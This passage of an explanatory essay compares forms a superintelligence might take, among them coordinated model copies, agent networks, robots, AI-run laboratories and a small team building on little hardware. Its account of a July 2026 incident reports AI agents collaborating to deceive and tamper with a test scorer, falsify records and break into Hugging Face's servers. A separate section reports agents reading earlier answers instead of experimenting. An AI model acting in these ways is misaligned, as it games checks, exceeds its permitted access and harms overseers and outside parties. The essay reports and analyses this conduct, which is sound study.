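Fast reading and a large working memory would change how the firm is organised. People read and talk slowly, so large organisations need layers of managers who summarise for one another. If each manager can supervise ten people, a million workers need six layers of management, and information gets lost at every layer. Today's models can read several books within seconds. A million daily reports of 300 words each come to about 3,000 books, which a system that read one book per second would finish in fifty minutes. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every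 employee. However, keeping a million reports in mind is harder than reading them, and current models still struggle with very long texts.

Instances of one model can pass on their memories whole and pool what they learn, whereas a human engineer has to explain a lesson to colleagues, who may misunderstand it. For now, models pool what they learn only in training, because deployed models stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to act well, because the observer never sees what its own choices would have caused.

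The last advantage is that an AI system can move between computers, possibly even while running. Its owner could move the whole engineering department to a newer data centre, or spread it over several, without losing staff who don't want to relocate.

Together these advantages could let copies of an agent that is only as good as one person form a superhuman organisation, though even a million copies would achieve little more than one if they duplicated each other's work.

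### Many different systems that trade and divide work

In the other account, no single system has to be as capable as a person in every field. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) traces this account to Eric Drexler's 2019 model of Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one all-purpose agent. The paper develops this into the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

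Their example is a financial report. Suppose an investor wants to know how a supermarket chain is doing, and four agents share the job:

1. Agent A plans the work and asks agent B for information. B can search the web, and it returns the chain's annual filings and some news about a new discount rival.
2. Agent C specialises in reading documents. From the filings, it extracts revenue of $200 million, $210 million and $214 million over three years, and profits of $10 million, $8.4 million and $6.4 million.
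3. Agent D can run code. It calculates that revenue grew by 7% while the profit margin fell from 5% to 3%.
4. Agent A combines the results and writes that the chain is selling more but earning less on each sale, possibly because of the rival.

Agent A had no tools of its own, B could not read the tables, C could not find the filings, and D had no figures until C supplied them. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them can produce alone. This would still be true if four companies had built them for other purposes and A had found the other three in a directory.

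Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates a market for specialists. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use one another. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse. If it becomes almost free, the network could grow very quickly, and a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make the whole network more capable. The network might also include people hired for narrow jobs or physical errands. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

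The economic argument for specialists may weaken as prices fall. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if the best general models become much cheaper, but a small saving may not cover the cost of finding a specialist and checking its work. Suppose a general model does a task for $1 and a specialist does it for 10 cents. If both prices fall tenfold, the saving shrinks from 90 cents to 9, while the cost of finding and checking the specialist may stay the same. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year since 2023. Machine abilities also tend to rise together, which favours general models.

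A patchwork AGI would also be only as general as a person. To become a superintelligence, it would have to outperform whole fields of experts, which would require the same speed and number of agents that Amodei's account relies on.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of a single giant mind is almost certainly wrong, because intelligence has always been social. They say each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of joining minds: larger groups among primates, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, yet the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself,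 give each copy a part, and merge the results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same.

Evans and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from inside individual models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking before they answer, produce something like a debate among several points of view. The models did better on hard problems when the researchers encouraged this style. In other models, the debates became more common even when developers rewarded only correct answers.

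This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence against a single giant mind, since all those voices came from one model. If one system can criticise its own reasoning, it may have less need of a society. The historical examples have a similar limit. People had to form groups because nobody could enlarge a human brain or copy its contents, but developers can do both with a model.

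### When a group counts as one agent

Whether a superintelligence is one agent or many matters for safety, because a group might pursue a goal that none of its members has, and testing each member separately would then miss it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes counting a group as one agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does. The members don't need a leader or a shared aim, and the criterion ignores what goes on inside them.

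The main example is a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, *a*, and the critic predicts the reward, *y*, which is then compared with the real reward, *r*. The actor's objective is to maximise *y* and the critic's is to minimise the gap between *y* and *r*, so neither part has the objective of maximising *r*.

Suppose two actions bring real rewards of 3 and 7. Once the critic predicts both correctly, the actor picks the action worth 7. If the world changes so that the other action brings 9, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. An observer who knew nothing about the actor and critic could have predicted the switch by treating the whole system as one agent seeking reward. Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise with causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what. They ask whether a simple diagram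 with one agent gives the same answers as the detailed diagram with two, including answers about what would happen if someone intervened, and for the actor and critic it does.

A definition like this could easily become empty, because anything can pass for an agent if it is given the right goal. A stone, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that is equally happy with every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat as interesting only agents whose behaviour changes with their circumstances. Whether a group counts as an agent also depends on the standard of rationality. Some groups fail the test if each member makes its best reply to the others, but pass under another standard. This matters for copies of one model, because a copy may be able to predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

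The definition allows for degrees, and Jørgensen and colleagues use it to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent. For a company with a million instances, a measure of degree is probably more useful than a yes or no, because the instances might act as one agent when they defend the company's network and as separate agents when they answer customers' emails.

### The message board of July 2026

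The largest documented case of AI agents forming an organisation by themselves happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in.

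On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a storage area that all the agents used for installing software, and it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened, and published their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

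The agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat that would work for everyone. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that they found one in less than four hours, when they worked out how the test generated its secret strings. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would study the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Hundreds of them worked on projects to swap the target software for an easier version, tamper with the scoring, or falsify the records.

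One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became the main coordinator. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed rules for claiming ownership of a job and for vetoing another agent's plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

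The attack that made the incident public grew out of this effort. Some agents tried to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One found working passwords on the internet, and on 11 July it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private files. Around 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for some hours. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

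The study of the scorer was the clearest case of the group doing what no member could do alone. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run, so no agent could observe its own scoring. Agents on the board got round this by recruiting others to leave behind a small program, submit, and let the program report back to the group. After many failures, one program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached some of the board's results alone.

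To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI systems read the written reasoning of 100 that joined during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the collective. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents noted that the attack went beyond their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them, though at least one agent declined to take part.

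The agents' willingness to help each other is the most surprising part. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. Some accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success. One agent under pressure to do so reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But the volunteers often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets or that had already seen a forbidden string and believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

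By the standard of Jørgensen and colleagues, the board behaved partly like one agent. Someone who assumed that the board wanted to defeat the scorer would have predicted the division of labour and the sacrifices, and would have done better than someone who assumed that each agent only wanted to pass its own test. But assuming that the board had this single goal would not have predicted the quarrels, or the agents that kept working on their own tasks throughout.

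The incident also fits the patchwork hypothesis, but only in part. The agents organised themselves without a designer, as the hypothesis predicts, but they were not a market of different specialists. Greenblatt reports that one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for roughly 5%. The agents rarely traded favours. Being nearly identical may have helped them coordinate, since they often understood messages that look far too short for a newcomer to understand.

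The evidence has gaps. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long records. About 7% of those records contained small tests in which an agent had faked what a command did. The faked passages they found were obvious, but more convincing ones would have been harder to notice.

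### Where more agents stop helping

The agents on the board never reached their main goal during the period the investigators studied, and their failures show what limits a large workforce. Many did the same work twice. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite an agreed hold. The message list grew so long that reading it became a burden, so two agents independently invented private mailboxes.

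Overhead like this can make a larger group slower than a smaller one. Suppose a job takes 10,000 hours of work that divides evenly, and each added agent gives everyone another 36 seconds of reading. A hundred agents finish in about 101 hours, almost all of it work. A thousand finish in 20 hours, half of it reading. Ten thousand take 101 hours again, 100 of them spent reading. Digital agents have an advantage because they read so fast. If each extra agent added only a hundredth as much reading time, the best team size would rise to 10,000 and the job would take two hours. Team size would still have a limit, but it would be well beyond the point at which a human team becomes unmanageable.

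Errors also accumulate in long chains of specialists. If each of the four agents in the financial example gets its step right 95% of the time, the report is right about 81% of the time. With twenty such steps, the figure falls to 36%. Agent A delegated C's step because it lacked the skill to do it, so it could not easily catch a mistake there.

Adding copies to check each other's work helps less than it seems, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong. A majority vote of eleven instances would be wrong only about 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if they all failed on the same questions, no matter how many instances voted. When a thousand copies estimate a number and their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, their average is only about as accurate as that of ten independent estimators.

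The agents on the message board made a mistake of this kind. Over a thousand of them, mostly copies of one model, spent days on a problem that did not exist, because OpenAI was not using a scorer that read their records. Any of them could have passed by submitting the string they had worked out on the first evening. A more varied group might have included an agent that doubted there was such a scorer and tried submitting the string.

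Copies could also share a deeper limit. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. They suggest that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. A million copies of that model would all lack the same ideas, and it is unclear why they would gain them by talking to each other. Numbers and speed might still be enough for problems that existing concepts can solve.

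No established law describes how ability grows with the number of agents. Genewein and colleagues think it could grow faster than the number itself. In the research they cite, larger teams get results faster but use more total compute, and the gain depends on how well the task divides and how the team is organised. They say human organisations gain both from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Today's AI teams gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical copies can gain anything more.

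Whether the agents' work could be checked explains some of the difference between success and failure so far. The thousand agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem were also copies of one model, but a computer could verify every line they wrote, so a shared mistake could not spread far. The agents on the message board had no such test for their belief about the scorer. A country of geniuses would probably advance fastest in mathematics and software, where such checks are easy, and have a harder time in subjects where it takes years to find out who is right.

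## A robot, or a laboratory run by AI

Researchers in chemistry and medicine usually settle disagreements by experiment, which requires someone or something to handle physical materials. Software agents can't do this on their own. That is one reason to picture superintelligence as a machine with a body, although films made the picture familiar long before most people had heard an argument for it.

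The idea that a superintelligence would take the form of a robot or an AI-run laboratory combines three independent claims. The popular claim is that a superintelligence will look like a person. Some researchers argue that a mind can only understand the world through a body of its own. Others say only that superhuman science will require machines that run experiments. Someone who finds humanoid robots silly could still consider an AI-run laboratory essential.

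### The human shape

The case for humanoid robots is practical. Stairs, door handles and tools suit a body with two arms and about a person's height, so a humanoid can use them without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Humanoids also draw crowds. The Straits Times' *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026) describes hundreds of them boxing, making lattes and doing laundry at an AI conference in Shanghai.

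None of this has much to do with intelligence. The model that plans a humanoid's movements could run on a computer in another building and control a different machine tomorrow. Robot makers also give up parts of the human shape when it suits them. Galbot, which the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) ranked among the five largest makers of humanoids, launched a two-armed robot for heavy loads that has wheels instead of legs. A superintelligence might use humanoids as tools without being one itself.

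### The argument that minds need bodies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the classic case for embodiment around 1990. AI programs of the time reasoned with facts that programmers typed in, such as that a person can sit on a chair. Brooks objected that the programmers had already done the hard part by deciding that the scene contained a chair. A camera records a real chair as patches of light that change with the viewing angle, and a table may hide half of it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that a system's ideas have to be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors.

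Brooks's robots worked in layers. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. The robots had no detailed internal map, because a robot can look again when it needs to locate a wall. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move well, and only a brief period afterwards to produce language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple to add once perception and movement work.

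Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is also evolutionary: seeing and walking feel effortless because natural selection has refined them for so long. Candelon and Asséo give a current example in *The jagged frontier gets a body* (2026). Robots can weld a car body to within a fraction of a millimetre, but clearing a cluttered kitchen table is still a research problem.

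If Moravec is right that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, machines should become excellent at reasoning while they are still clumsy. People often cite him in support of embodiment, but this is evidence against Brooks's view that machines would need the physical skills first.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and left Meta in 2025 to found a company called AMI Labs, has a newer argument that most knowledge of the physical world never gets written down. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes per second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person well over 100,000 years to read. He wants AI systems to learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions in abstract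 terms, and to plan by choosing the actions whose predicted results come closest to a goal.

Counting bytes probably exaggerates the child's advantage, because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before it, while a textbook condenses what thousands of people found out. People who have been blind from birth take in far less data and reason just as well, though they still touch things and move around.

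LeCun's approach also depends less on a body than it seems to, because a model can learn mostly from video. His former team at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

Bernt Børnich, who founded the humanoid maker 1X, argued in a 2025 TED talk that robots must live and learn among people to become truly intelligent. Tesla has a narrower plan for its humanoid, Optimus. As Hu (2026) reports in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla has no large fleet of robots to collect training data the way its cars do, so it must build many robots to practise in an "Optimus Academy". This may well be the best way to teach a robot to use its hands, but nobody has shown that it would also teach a robot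 to do physics.

### What models learned without a body

The strong form of the claim, that a system without a body cannot really understand anything, had become hard to defend by late 2026. Systems trained mainly on text and code had proved long-open conjectures, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and, according to Anthropic, designed electronic devices that worked. A defender of embodiment could dismiss the mathematics as pure symbol manipulation, but the devices are harder to dismiss because a design works only if it correctly accounts for how physical parts behave.

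Another possible reply is that these models get their grounding from the people who wrote the text, all of whom had bodies. This is true, but if a machine can acquire the knowledge second-hand, only those people needed bodies, which contradicts the main claim that the machine needs one of its own.

It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that some abilities, above all skilled handling of objects, are very hard to learn from text. *WorldEdge* (2026), an experiment in simulated houses, shows the division between deciding what to do and carrying out the movements quite clearly. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol decided what a robot should do next, and ready-made skills carried out the movements. The combination met the goals of 90 out of 149 tasks. Five control policies that had learned to move robots met none of the goals in the tasks they attempted.

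The comparison makes the language model look better than it should, because the researchers had tuned the ready-made skills in the same houses they used for the test. On a separate set of single-room tasks, the language model met only 9 of 29 goals. Still, a model trained mostly on text had enough household common sense to choose sensible steps, as long as something else carried them out.

How much robotic dexterity matters for superintelligence depends on what counts as a task. If "virtually all tasks" includes plumbing and surgery, no system qualifies until robots become dexterous. Genewein and colleagues focus on cognitive tasks, which do not require dexterity. That focus is reasonable, but it settles part of the dispute by definition.

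### What robots could do by late 2026

In August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The winning time a year earlier had been 21.5 seconds. Candelon and Asséo write that the robot could not stop and crashed into the padded barrier after the finish line. They attribute this to balance-control systems having advanced faster than the systems that turn perception into action.

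Household work is a better test of general ability because no two homes are alike. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels attempts activities ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Entrants get 200 human-guided demonstrations of each activity, about 1,950 hours in all. An attempt succeeds only if the robot meets every condition of the goal, though meeting three of four conditions still earns 0.75 points.

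eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that the top team achieved full success 12.4% of the time on an earlier version of this test. On RLBench, an older set of more controlled simulated tasks, the best method reached 89.4%. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, describes the first result as success in 12% of "real household tasks", but they took place in a simulator. Physical robots also have to deal with worn joints and slippery plates, so a low score there is unlikely to improve in a real kitchen.

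Success varies enormously from one task to the next, and not always in the order a person would expect. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested programs that control a simulated robot on arrangements of objects that the developers had held back. After a round of improvements, the programs achieved these success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 82% |
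| Fold clothes | 59% |
| Plug in a charger | 23% |
| Insert a key | 18% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% |

Many failed attempts get partway to the goal. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, a robot model called DreamZero completed under 5% of its tasks but scored about 34 on a measure of progress. All four models tested did worse in conditions that differed from their training. Partial progress has little commercial value if a person has to finish the job. Even a high success rate may not be enough in a factory, since a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift with 99% reliability would need help about ten times.

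Manufacturers are nevertheless building humanoids quickly. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, as reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Other estimates for the first half differ widely. TechNode (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who counts more than 40,000 from China alone. The gap is too large to be explained by counting errors, so the estimates probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

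Shipments are also a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or roughly 2,900 and 1,100 robots. Industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% according to TechNode, though "commercial" may include robots that greet customers in shops.

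American companies are further behind in production. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's reading of a stock-market filing, says Agility Robotics earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its main customer. Tesla started producing Optimus in October on a line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk expects reaching that rate to take at least another year. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) names hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles.

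Candelon and Asséo expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years and to give general help in homes within 10 to 15 years. Asséo helps sell AGIBOT's humanoids in Europe, so he has no obvious reason to be pessimistic about home robots.

### Experiments as a loop

A machine can do experiments without a general-purpose body. In an automated laboratory, software forms a hypothesis and designs an experiment to test it, robots carry out the experiment, and instruments measure the result. The software then revises its hypothesis and starts again.

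Ross King and his colleagues in Britain built the pioneering example, a robot scientist called Adam, which studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that some chemical reactions took place in yeast but didn't know which genes made them possible. Adam proposed a gene that might be responsible for a reaction, chose a strain of yeast without that gene, and grew it with and without certain nutrients. Its instruments tracked growth by measuring how cloudy the liquid became. If the strain grew poorly unless it was given the substance that the missing reaction would have produced, the hypothesis became more likely. The team confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand and published them in a 2009 paper, *The automation of science*.

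King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against tropical diseases. Ordinary drug screening tests every compound in a collection, but Eve tested some of them, learned which chemical features seemed to matter, and used that to choose which to test next.

Later laboratories applied the same idea to other materials. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) surveys several, including CAMEO, which searches for new inorganic materials, and a free-roaming robot that takes over a researcher's tasks. CAMEO uses Bayesian active learning, which means it tracks the uncertainty in its predictions and picks the experiments likely to be most informative.

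Language models added the ability to read papers, write code and use instruments they were not specially built for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews early examples such as ChemCrow, which combined a language model with 18 chemistry tools and made selected compounds by following an expert-designed workflow. It concludes that such systems can automate parts of the cycle of planning experiments, running them and learning from the results, using a limited set of equipment, which falls well short of a general scientist that can work unattended.

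### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and various chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture has produced.

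Each round worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. A plate held 78 different recipes, with four copies of each, and the remaining wells were for standards and controls.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out.
3. Robotic arms and a transport track moved each plate between machines that added the liquids, usually kept the plate warm for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
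4. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which wrote up its observations in a notebook and designed the next round.

The project tested about 29,500 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in those rounds had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

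People still did a lot of the work. They prepared and loaded the chemicals, wrote all the programs that ran the robots, fixed solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Results jumped in the fourth round, but by then people had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and given GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper that described the record it was trying to beat. It is therefore unclear how much of the jump was due to GPT-5's own reasoning.

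The comparison with the record has weaknesses too. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's published results, and Smith and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with a conventional search program using the same robots and number of plates. When they used one of the new recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard test showed only six of them clearly, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The project is good evidence that a language model can run a long series of real experiments with few blunders, but much weaker evidence of scientific insight, because the researchers had already chosen the question and the measure of success.

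### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

A British funding agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tested insight more directly by asking whether AI could discover rules it could not have read about. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth. The AI had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules by experiment.

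The system, called Albert, divides the work among several instances of one model. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes competing hypotheses, a Director picks one to test, and a Technician carries out the experiment without changing the plan. When the records become too long, a Chronicler summarises them. The cycle repeats until the Director decides to submit a theory or time runs out.

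GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any one of ecology, physics and genetics, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules overall. By December 2026 both models were months behind the best ones, and scores had risen steeply over the six months before the test.

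These results are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat or recombine laws they have read, since the rules of these worlds contradict what the models learned about Earth. The results don't show whether a model could invent a concept as new as curved spacetime, because the designers wrote the rules using existing ideas and everything in the worlds was observable.

The scoring was also generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and kept the best result, but picking the best result requires knowing the answers. They did not subtract points for false rules, so a theory with three true laws and two invented ones scored the same as a theory with only the three true ones. A scientist given the first theory would have to spend time and money finding out which laws to discard.

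Another ARIA test measured whether models use experiments wisely. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. When the models could also write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of the Gemini models' programs were too large to finish in the available computing time. Letting Albert write code or remember useful strategies helped surprisingly little on its own.

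In early runs, some of Albert's agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run from the others. Cheating this way is harder in a real laboratory because there is no answer key to find, although an AI could still tamper with the measurements.

### How much science needs a laboratory

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and better reasoning can extract more from past experiments. In other cases, reasoning can narrow the possible answers, but someone eventually has to test them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test, and notes that few AI discoveries had been confirmed by experiment as of 2025. So superhuman science would still need experiments in much of biology, chemistry and medicine. It is a separate question whether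 robots would have to run those experiments or people could run them for the AI.

Automation could greatly speed up some of this work. Ginkgo's reactions usually took 20 hours, so six months would in principle allow about 200 consecutive rounds. The project completed six, so the chemistry was clearly not the main delay. In a clinical trial, the patients' biology often takes the time, and a faster robot cannot make a disease progress sooner. An AI-run laboratory would therefore outpace conventional ones first in fields where experiments are small, quick and easy to repeat.

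Such laboratories also avoid the problem of dexterity instead of solving it. Every sample at Ginkgo sat in a standard-size plate that the robots could grip the same way each time, so they never had to insert a key or fold a shirt. Field ecologists and surgeons cannot standardize what they handle in this way, so research in those fields will probably depend on human hands for longer.

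## A system that a small team builds with little hardware

Some people expect a handful of researchers to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, with no product to sell and little for outsiders to notice. This scenario is nicknamed a "brain in a box in a basement". Such a project would be cheaper and easier to hide than an AI-run laboratory, which needs robots, instruments and people to load the chemicals.

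How plausible this scenario is depends mostly on how many new ideas it would take to build a superintelligence. If it takes thousands of small improvements, large companies and the wider research community will find most of them, and everyone will see the systems get better. If only one or two insights are missing, a small team could find them first and pass everyone else.

### The debate of 2008

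Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the boxed AI in the games described earlier, argued that a few insights could be enough to build such a system. He made the case in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI system's ability. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a design for a system that can improve itself, and that the system might then go from below human level to far above it in less than a week.

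One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that a week only seems short to people. A processor that takes two billion steps per second needs about six days for 10¹⁵ steps and about 160 years for 10¹⁹. He saw no reason why the number of steps should fall in that fairly narrow range, so he expected less than a week or more than a century. He called this a naive version of the argument, and it is. People would design the system, buy its chips and run its first experiments, and that work takes months or years, the range he considered unlikely.

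Hanson asked his readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each round of better tools to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a small team with a self-improving AI should be more believable.

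Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had already come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Yet these tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped him much, because good tools also require "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

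Yudkowsky thought an AI project differs from other engineering projects in how quickly its output feeds back into the work. A better computer mouse doesn't change the engineer's brain, but an AI system that improves its own design becomes a better designer.

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added some. The winner's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier, and it shrinks when rivals can copy one another or need one another's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how few the crucial choices in AI are and how fast ideas about them leak.

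Language models have so far developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies spending enormous sums on systems of similar ability. Anyone who still expects a small team to build superintelligence with little hardware therefore has to argue that it will come from something other than language models.

### A learning method like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes that argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance picture language models improving smoothly into superintelligence. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that a different kind of AI will suddenly overtake them.

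Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks that all of it runs more or less the same learning method, starting from random connections. The method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome. It must also be very general, because the same brain that evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories and only toy simulations of them. Byrnes concludes that there is a learning method far better than today's that nobody has found yet.

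Byrnes thinks language models lack this method. People can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without another kind of being stepping in to keep them on track, which the AI systems of mid-2025 could not do. A person can also improve quickly at steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, and nobody has to redesign their brain first. To teach a language model a new trade, however, developers often collect special data and build practice environments. He regards all that data, hardware and engineering as a costly substitute for the missing method.

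The results of 2026 have made Byrnes's view of language models harder to defend. In an interview early that year, he said he would probably have guessed too low if forced to predict what they could do by then. He still expected them to fail at building new ideas on top of other new ideas for centuries with no outside source of knowledge, as humanity has done.

The missing method would also need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level and then run it at human speed. He expects real teams to use about ten data-centre chips to save time.

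### Why it would pass human level quickly

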